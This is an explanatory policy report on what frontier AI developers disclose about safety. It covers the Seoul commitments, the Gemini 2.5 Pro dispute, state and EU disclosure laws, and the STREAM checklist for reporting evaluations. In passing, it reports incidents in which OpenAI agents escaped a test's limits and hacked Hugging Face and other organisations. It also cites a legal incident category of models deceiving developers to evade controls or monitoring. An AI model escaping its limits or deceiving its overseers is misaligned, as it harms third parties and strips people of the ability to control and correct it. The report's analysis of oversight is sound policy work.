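# What frontier AI developers disclose about safety to governments and outsiders, and what they withhold

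## What the Seoul commitments ask developers to disclose

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that 16 AI companies made on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea. The companies promised to look for severe risks in their most advanced models, to hold those risks below limits they would set in advance, and to make their approaches "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". Companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East made this transparency promise in the same words, so it is a natural starting point for working out what AI developers ought to tell outsiders about safety.

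The promises apply only to frontier AI. The signatories define this as general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and whose abilities equal or surpass those of the most advanced models (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, reproduced by AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies). A model is the trained program itself, and a system is the product a company builds around it, such as a chatbot. Because the definition is relative, the threshold rises as the leading models improve. A developer whose newest model trails the leaders by a few months could argue that the promises don't cover it, and the signatories named nobody to decide whether they do.

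### Who signed

The UK government presented the 16 as the most significant AI companies in the world in a press release issued the same day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more joined on 7 February 2025.

| Headquarters | Signed in May 2024 | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
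| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.ai |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The country matters because the signatories single out their "home governments" as recipients of information that the public does not see, and a company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For eleven of the twenty that is the United States. The United Kingdom, which helped to broker the commitments, is home government to none of them, unless one counts Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, as a signatory in its own right. (The press release has "Google / Google DeepMind" in its list; the commitments have only "Google".)

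DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is not among the signatories of the Seoul commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 that closely resembles the international commitments.

### Frameworks, evaluations, system cards and safety cases

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework, for instance, requires stronger safeguards for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The frameworks vary a good deal. Of the twelve that METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine include capability thresholds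 of this kind and eight include conditions for halting development.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic, for example, ran trials of how useful novices found one of its models and scored the model's answers to a public set of biology questions, to judge how much it could help with biological weapons. Developers usually publish such results in a *system card*, a document released with a model that describes its evaluations, limits and safeguards. Google and some others call it a model card.

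A *safety case* is more ambitious. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. A system card may report a low score on a test of dangerous biology, but in a safety case the developer has to explain why a low score on that test makes the model acceptable to release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers can already write rudimentary safety cases from their existing frameworks, but that those for future systems will probably need significant research breakthroughs.

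Of these documents, only the safety framework appears by name in the commitments, and only the framework has a due date. The signatories promised to publish theirs by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. (Twelve of the twenty had one out by METR's count that December.)

### Three outcomes, eight paragraphs

The commitments consist of a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes. Outcome 1 (paragraphs I to V) is that companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. Outcome 2 (paragraph VI) is that they are accountable for developing and deploying those models safely. Paragraph VI commits them to keep to the first five paragraphs and to assign people and resources to do so. Outcome 3 (paragraphs VII and VIII) is that outsiders, including governments, can see how the companies manage risk and accountability, to an appropriate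 degree.

The numbering causes some confusion because the commitments include both an Outcome 3 and a Paragraph III. In discussions of transparency, "the third Seoul commitment" means Outcome 3. Paragraph III is a separate promise to set out how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds.

### What paragraph VII promises the public

In the first half of paragraph VII, the signatories promise "public transparency on the implementation of the above (I-VI)". The natural reading of "implementation" is that the public should hear what a company did and what it found, as well as what it planned. A safety framework describes what a company intends to test and what limits it has set, but not what happened when the company tested its latest model. The preamble already contains the promise to publish a framework, so paragraph VII would add very little if it covered only the plan.

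On that reading, the promise covers everything in paragraphs I to VI. Paragraph I concerns assessing risk across a model's whole life, before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, so it includes models that are never released. Paragraph II covers the thresholds, how the company set them, whether a model has breached one and how close it has come. Paragraphs III and IV cover the safeguards and the steps that follow if a model exceeds a threshold, which in the extreme case means not developing or deploying it. Paragraph V covers continued investment in this work, and paragraph VI covers who in the company is accountable for it. A developer that published its thresholds but not how its newest model compared with them would have kept only part of its promise, unless an exception applied.

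The exception is broad. Signatories may withhold information insofar as publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Both grounds seem reasonable. A full record of how a model helped a tester work towards making a pathogen would also help others trying to make one, and a rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a company trains its safeguards.

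Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a news report from the time, called the public promise limited for this reason and said that companies "will not have to provide any information" where the exception applies. This slightly overstates the exception, because "except insofar as" excuses only the harmful part of a disclosure. A company can leave out the harmful details and still publish the finding that its model crossed the threshold.

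The words about disproportion may qualify both grounds for withholding information or only the commercial one. If they qualify both, a company can withhold a test result on grounds of risk only if it thinks the added risk outweighs the benefit of publishing. Otherwise, any increase in risk, however slight, is enough to justify withholding it. That would exempt much of what the companies promised to disclose, since nearly any detail about a model's weaknesses is of some use to someone who wants to exploit them. The words clearly do apply to commercial information, so a company must disclose even sensitive information whose release would harm it if the public benefit is large enough.

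### What goes to trusted actors instead

The second half of paragraph VII covers information that is unsuitable for the public. The companies say they "should still share more detailed information" of this kind with trusted actors, "as appropriate". Their only examples of trusted actors are a company's home government and a body that government appoints. The term could presumably also cover a foreign government's testing institute or an outside evaluator, meaning an organisation other than the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. The British institute would often have to qualify as a foreign institute, because many signatories have their headquarters outside Britain.

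This sentence on private sharing is the weakest in Outcome 3. The numbered paragraphs are introduced by "They will", but this sentence uses "should", and "as appropriate" weakens it further. That is a problem because private sharing is supposed to make up for the exception to public disclosure. If a company withheld a result from the public as too dangerous, and then from its government as not appropriate to share, it would defeat the purpose of the paragraph, but a critic would struggle to name the words it had broken.

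### Paragraph VIII and the promise to explain changes

Paragraph VIII commits the signatories to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, judging whether the safety framework is adequate, and checking whether the company follows it. The words "if at all" mean that companies must describe outside involvement but need not allow any. A company that wrote "no outsider has reviewed our framework" would have complied on that point. The requirement still has some force, because that sentence would be embarrassing to write and readers could compare it with what a rival had written.

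Paragraph VIII also lacks the exception for risk and commercial sensitivity, which sits in paragraph VII and applies to paragraphs I to VI. On a strict reading, then, a developer cannot plead confidentiality when someone asks whether a government institute tested its model, even if it may withhold what the institute found. (The word "public" is missing from the paragraph's promise too, so a company might say that it had given its explanation in private. Given the wording of Outcome 3 as a whole, that seems a weak defence where nobody outside can confirm it.)

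In the preamble, the signatories also note that their approaches "may evolve" and promise to be open about any changes and the reasons for them "through public updates". Those approaches have since changed a great deal. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, eight of them later than the Seoul summit. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

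The preamble arguably lets companies revise their commitments, because it describes paragraphs I to VIII as their approaches to meeting the three outcomes and says those approaches may evolve. Even the promise in paragraph IV to stop in the extreme case seems open to revision. But a company that changes its framework without publishing its reasons has broken its word, and an outsider can establish this far more easily than a failure to be "appropriately" transparent.

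### What the wording leaves open

The commitments don't appoint anyone to judge whether a developer has properly used the exception in paragraph VII. In practice the developer weighs the societal benefit of publishing against the commercial cost, since nobody else has seen the information. Because the developer bears that cost while most of the benefit goes to others, it is likely to withhold too much even when it acts in good faith. Leaving the decision with the developer still has some merit, because a company knows better than an official what a rival could infer from a given table of results, and nobody can take back a mistaken publication. But a trusted outsider could read the withheld material and say whether the reason for withholding it is sound, and no signatory promised to arrange this.

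Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro led to a dispute over which documents count and how soon they are due. Google opened the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics saw this as a breach of the company's public commitments, including those it had made at an international summit. That August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI (2025), as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They complained that Google had published only a minimal card, a month after release, with no substantive detail about outside testing. According to a timeline that PauseAI compiled, Google had said it regarded the release as "experimental". Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling the Seoul commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute,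 had checked the model. *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*, which quotes TIME's report, adds that the company named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers and said the institute received the model only after release.

Each side can cite the text. The letter's signatories relied on the words "before deploying", but those come from paragraph I, which governs when a company must assess a model, not when it must publish. Paragraph VII gives no date. The commitments also don't mention system cards; the closest passage is a line in the preamble about publicly reporting models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. A system card that is late and short on detail therefore doesn't contradict any specific sentence in the commitments.

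Nothing in the text, however, supports the "experimental" label. The commitments cover frontier models, and making one available to anybody who wants it is deployment in any ordinary sense. The lawmakers also have the stronger argument on paragraph VIII. Google had an explanation to give about its outside testers, but it did not give it until August, though journalists had asked in the spring. Still, the lawmakers also called on Google to set a specific timeline for future safety reports, which suggests that the Seoul commitments did not set one.

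The commitments also set no rules for what a government may do with the material it receives. They neither permit nor forbid filing it away, passing it to an ally, using it as evidence against the company, or publishing it. A company that can't tell where its material will end up has a reason to send less of it. The public can't know whether anyone with authority has read the material withheld from it.

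The text specifies no consequence for a breach. In July 2025 a British MP asked the technology secretary for the government's assessment of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The junior minister's written answer left open whether the company had complied (Clark, 2025, *Google*). The minister expected signatories to "stand by their agreements", mentioned continuing talks between developers and the AI Security Institute, and welcomed Google's latest safety framework and its plans to publish safety cases. Asked in a second question what the government was doing to make all the signatories keep their commitments, the minister repeated the expectation and the mention of talks almost word for word (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

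Few people close to the summit had thought promises alone would be enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments on the day but said they would "obviously" have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures. Computer Weekly noted that four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to let the British institute test models before release. Politico reported that three of them had still not provided access in late April 2024.

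In January 2025, the British government said in a written answer that it intended to build binding requirements on the Seoul promises (UK Parliament, 2025). Twenty months later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, was still asking a minister whether voluntary commitments were sufficient. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), was prompted by an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Legislators elsewhere, including in the European Union and California, have made some disclosures compulsory.

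On 29 September 2026, six Seoul signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) also signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Once the auditors start work, the six companies will have more to report under paragraph VIII, though the auditors' findings may not be made public.

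### Questions to put to a developer

The clauses of Outcome 3 and the preamble turn fairly easily into questions. A signatory has promised answers to these, though it may invoke the exception in paragraph VII for the first four:

1. What risks did the company assess for its newest model, and at which stages: before training, during training, before release?
2. What are its thresholds, how did it choose them, and how close has the newest model come to each?
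3. Which safeguards keep the model within the thresholds, and what will the company do if they fail?
4. Who inside the company is responsible for keeping to the safety framework?
5. Which outsiders took part in assessing the risks, in judging the framework, and in checking that the company keeps to it? If none did, where does the company say so?
6. What has changed since the previous version of the framework, and where are the published reasons?

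The next five concern matters that the commitments leave open. A company can decline to answer them without breaking its word, and a developer that never signed can decline all eleven, but it is hard to judge the answers above without them:

7. Which models does the company count as frontier models, and does it include those it uses only internally?
8. What has it left out of its published account, and is the reason in each case risk or commercial sensitivity?
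9. Which government or other trusted actor has the fuller account, and what may the recipient do with it?
10. How long after releasing a model will the company publish its safety results?
11. Has anyone outside the company read the withheld part and agreed that there was good reason to withhold it?

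## Which disclosures the law requires, from whom and by when

Three American states and the European Union have turned parts of the Seoul promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, by the law firm Goodwin (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the Illinois duties start a year later. The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

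The governor of New York signed a first version of the state's law in December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original rules and replaced them with ones much closer to California's, so older descriptions of the law can mislead.

### Which developers the laws cover

The state laws share nearly all their definitions. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any further training after the main run. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

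Most of the duties apply only to large developers. A frontier developer with less revenue has to report serious incidents and publish a few basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, but it does not need a safety framework. The main penalty clauses in California and New York also cover only large developers. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars but earned little could therefore train one of the world's most capable models, fail to report an incident, and face no fine under those clauses.

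The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue test. Its duties for these models are broad, and the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed way to meet them. Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act.

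None of these definitions depends on where a developer has its headquarters or whether it signed at Seoul. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but that may exclude few of the leading models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three state laws together to work as a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in all three states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

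The table lists the main duties of a large developer. The New York column follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, except for the penalties, which come from an earlier version, the engrossed bill. The EU's maximum fine comes from Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

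| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits 1 January 2028 | Duties August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
| Revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | No test |
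| To the public | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where needed to manage risk |
| To an authority | Summaries of risk from internal use | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Under the Code, the full framework and a report on each model |
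| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

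The EU can fine a developer with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million, while a first violation in any of the three states carries a penalty of at most $1 million. A large company could treat that as an expense, so the state laws probably depend more on embarrassment and the fear of a public lawsuit by an attorney general than on the money.

### What a developer must publish in California and New York

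The first document is the safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". It must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and how it handles risk from models it uses internally. California requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. New York's officials could use that wording to demand a fuller document than the one California already accepts.

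A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This turns the Seoul promise to explain changes into a legal duty with a deadline. But a developer could change its framework on 25 January, release a model under the new version on 1 February, and not publish that version until 24 February.

The developer must also follow the framework it has published and can be fined if it doesn't, which goes considerably further than the Seoul commitments. But the developer writes the framework, and its lawyers have a reason to keep the commitments vague, because breaking a precise one is easier to prove.

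The second document is the transparency report, due before or at release. A large developer's report must summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that its framework called for, give their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. If SB 53 had been in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the model had passed the compute threshold, Google would have had to publish these summaries by the day of release. Labelling the model "experimental" would probably not have exempted it. The statute exempts access given to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate a model, but that description does not easily fit a chatbot that anyone may use.

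Both states let developers redact these documents, on condition that they explain the redactions as far as they safely can.

Illinois has similar requirements, but their start date is less clear. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, by the law firm McDermott, gives 2028 as the start of transparency reporting. But the Act postpones only the framework and the audit to that year. It sets no separate start date for the transparency report, so the general date of 1 January 2027 seems to apply. A developer that publishes a full report for California anyway loses little by assuming the earlier date, provided it also puts the summaries in the machine-readable format that Illinois requires.

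### What goes only to the authorities

Large developers must send the state summaries of the risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries stay confidential. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but includes nothing about safety unless officials add to the required contents. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and developers must register by 1 January.

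New York's disclosure duties may grow without a new law. The office that runs the scheme can consider further reporting or publication requirements, including requiring developers to provide information after an incident and to send their frameworks to the office.

All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident". The three states define this in the same way, and it covers four kinds of event:

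- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

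This is a high threshold. If an AI agent broke into another company's servers, hurt nobody and did modest damage, the incident would count only if it met the fourth description. Whether it did could depend on what the developer believed about the model's deception.

### The European arrangement and its enforcement

In the three states, developers must publish most of the required documents on their websites, and officials receive little else. The EU Code, as published in July 2025, instead commits signatories to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, their full safety framework within five business days of finalising it, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on the EU market. The public receives only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. Separately, the Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the content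 used to train their models, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes.

The AI Office has much stronger powers than the state agencies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese news report. But it has few staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

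The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, after their agents had hacked outside organisations that summer. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

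Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's duties depend on a developer placing a model on the market, and that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before then. A developer could therefore argue that a model that escaped during internal testing was not yet covered. If that argument succeeds, the strongest of the four enforcement regimes will not cover some of the most worrying models.

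### Why California chose disclosure first

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025 the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by an expert working group, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". The findings at the start of SB 53 credit the group with "sound principles for policy".

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the law as a response to an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government which regulates early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Requiring disclosure lets the government act now while it learns. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and to disclose the evidence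 behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. Brookings, in *What is California's AI safety law*, similarly describes the law as a way to build evidence without halting the technology's development.

This seems a sensible response to real ignorance, but it works only if the disclosures contain information that legislators could not have got otherwise. The Carnegie report therefore concentrates on choices that the statute leaves to officials, such as which companies the law should cover. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can tell that a model is covered. A compute threshold does poorly here because outsiders can usually only estimate how much compute a company used.

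Lawmakers also have to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. A vague framework gives the state little evidence and is hard to violate. A very detailed one might tie a company to tests that are out of date within months, or push it to promise only what it is certain to achieve. A reasonable compromise would be to require enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed its framework, but let the company choose the tests.

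Singer and colleagues also raise the question of how officials should triage information about incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. If it receives many reports and has few specialists, the order in which it reads them could matter more than the deadline for sending them. (One of the report's writers has since joined that office, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic. Neither move discredits the work, but readers may want to know of them.)

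### The missing check, and what Illinois adds

Critics object that SB 53 relies a good deal on trust and provides for little verification, and its text supports their objection. The law does not give the Office of Emergency Services the power to inspect a developer, test a model or demand the evidence behind a transparency report. A developer must state the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it is not required to use any.

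The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the Attorney General. These safeguards would help expose a company that lied about its results, but they are much less useful against one that ran a weak test and reported the result honestly, particularly as the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The protections for employees also depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to report it. Singer and colleagues, who think well of the law overall, accept that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

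Illinois goes further than California and New York. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, identifies annual independent audits as the notable difference. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the rules on its framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and redactions. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

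Under the Illinois law, an outside auditor will compare a company's redacted documents with the originals, and its practice with its framework. Steve Wimmer, a policy adviser quoted in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, is therefore partly right that the law "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". But the auditor has to judge only whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework was any good, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily. The audit also doesn't cover incident reporting, because that is in a different section of the Act. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and the state has a right only to the redacted report.

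### A worked example

Suppose a California developer had revenues above $500 million in 2026 and has signed the EU Code. On Monday 1 February 2027, it releases a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in California, New York and the EU. At 9 a.m. on Sunday 21 February, it discovers that an agent running on the model went out of control at a hospital, causing a patient's death. Loss of control that causes a death is a critical safety incident in both states, and a death is also a serious incident under the Code.

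| Deadline in 2027 | What is due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Registration in New York | New York's office |
| 1 January | Safety framework (required in California since 2026) | The public |
| 1 February | Transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments and results | The public |
| 1 February | Model report under the Code; the full framework is due earlier | EU AI Office |
| 22 February, 9 a.m. | Warning, if the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police |
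| 24 February, 9 a.m. | Incident report (72 hours) | New York's office |
| 3 March | First incident report (10 days for a death) | EU AI Office |
| 8 March | Incident report (15 days) | California's Office of Emergency Services |

In practice, the shortest deadline will determine when the developer files all its reports. Once it has written a report for New York, it has little to gain by delaying its California report another twelve days. If it also operates in Illinois, the state's emergency agency and Attorney General must receive a report by the same Wednesday morning.

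The example assumes that everyone agrees when the developer discovered the incident. The timing is likely to be less clear in real cases, which might involve an odd log entry on Thursday, a worried engineer on Friday and a meeting on Sunday. New York's 72 hours run from a determination that an incident has occurred *or* from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer might argue that the "or" lets it wait for a formal determination. Delay is harder to defend in Illinois, which has only the reasonable-belief test. If Thursday's log entry was enough for a reasonable belief, the Illinois report was due on Sunday.

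The public is entitled to very little information. California and New York exempt the incident reports from their public-records laws. California's next annual report on incidents and New York's first are due in January 2028. By law, both go to the governor and legislators, and they will contain only anonymised and aggregated information. The developer would have to disclose something to the public sooner only if it made a material change to its framework or released a new or substantially modified model.

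### What Outcome 3 covers and these laws do not

The laws improve on Outcome 3, mainly by setting dates, but they leave parts of it voluntary, including disclosure about models that a developer never releases. Paragraph VII covers these models too, but the state laws require a public report only when a model is deployed, and the EU duties depend on placing it on the market. A developer may therefore keep its most capable model for its own staff for a year without telling the public what its tests found.

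The Seoul text also covers how close a model has come to the company's thresholds. California and New York require a summary of the results but set no minimum level of detail. A company might comply by stating only that "the model did not reach the threshold", which could describe a model that fell far short or one that nearly crossed it.

None of the four laws requires an American developer to give the US government what it withholds from the public. A developer that redacts a document under California or New York law must keep the original for five years but need not show it to anyone. Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives fuller documents, but it is not an American developer's home government. The US executive order on access to models before release is a separate matter.

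Paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments remains the most voluntary. The state laws require developers to report how outside evaluators helped assess a model, and Illinois will add a check on whether companies follow their frameworks. But paragraph VIII also covers disclosure of outsiders' role in judging whether the framework itself is adequate. A developer could consult nobody on that question, never mention it, and still comply with all three state laws.

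## Reporting the results of safety evaluations

California and New York require large developers to summarise their test results but don't specify how detailed a summary must be, and a score without detail can mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. An earlier model, o1, had also scored 59%, so o3 seemed no more capable at this. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model chooses one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

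*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes this case and suggests that the easier version may no longer have distinguished between strong models. OpenAI's figure was accurate, and the company stated which format it had used, but few readers would have known how much the format mattered.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

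STREAM (Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is a checklist of what a developer should publish about each test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) presented it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score. It has 28 criteria, but at most 23 apply to any one test because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. A developer gets one point for each criterion it meets in full, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and otherwise nothing.

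The criteria boil down to seven things that a reader needs to know:

| | What the developer should report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The type of attacker, the weapon, the ability that would help, and a sample question | The test may have little to do with the danger |
| Task | Number of questions, answer format, origin of the answer key, method of grading | Easy formats and poor answer keys distort scores |
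| Model | The version tested, how it differs from the released one, and the safeguards in force | The public may get a different model |
| Effort | Prompts, tools, number of attempts, limits on time and computing | A half-hearted test makes a capable model look safe |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the developer obtained them, or a reason for having none | A score of 60% means little by itself |
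| Result | Average or best score, margin of error, number of runs, results under other conditions | Chance may explain a small difference |
| Decision | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, any disagreement among staff, and the time they had to consider the results | Without this, any score could support any conclusion |

The threat matters because a score is evidence only about the ability the test measures. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group that wants to make a dangerous pathogen, has at most undergraduate training in science and about $15,000, and finds laboratory technique a major barrier. Good troubleshooting advice would remove a real obstacle for this group. It would help a state weapons programme with its own virologists much less, so a developer worried about states would need another test.

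A model that fails an easy test very probably lacks the ability being tested, but the developer learns little if it passes. In another of STREAM's sample texts, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice laboratory test is strong evidence that a model can't troubleshoot like an expert, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score is only a reason to test further. Developers should set such thresholds before they run the test, because it is tempting to move them afterwards.

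*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers may reword the prompts, let the model search the web, take the best of several answers, or train the model further on similar tasks. Users will keep finding such methods for months after release, so a tester who gives up early will underestimate the risk. To meet STREAM's minimum standard, a report must list the elicitation methods used. Full credit requires much more, including the limits on computing and, if possible, sample prompts.

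Safeguards complicate this. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will get a low score, which shows that the refusals work on ordinary requests. It doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and someone who finds a way past the refusals will get whatever is there. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing with safeguards and without them. (Removing safeguards doesn't always reveal more. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, o1 scored *higher* with its safeguards than without.)

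The fewer questions a test has, the less precise its score. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 was a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge. If a model answers 60% of 33 questions correctly, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 77%. With 330 questions, the interval would be about 55% to 65%. A developer with a threshold of 70% could be fairly confident that the model was below it after 330 questions, but not after 33.

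A comparison with human experts can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if the experts do badly because they are rushed or have no reason to try. STREAM therefore asks developers to report how they recruited the experts, how long the experts had, which tools they could use and what motivated them.

### What STREAM cannot tell a reader

STREAM assesses how a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get full marks, though readers could then see that it was poor. Developers get credit only for information in the system card, so human scores published in a benchmark's own paper don't count unless the developer repeats them. That seems strict, but otherwise readers would have to look up a separate paper for every test.

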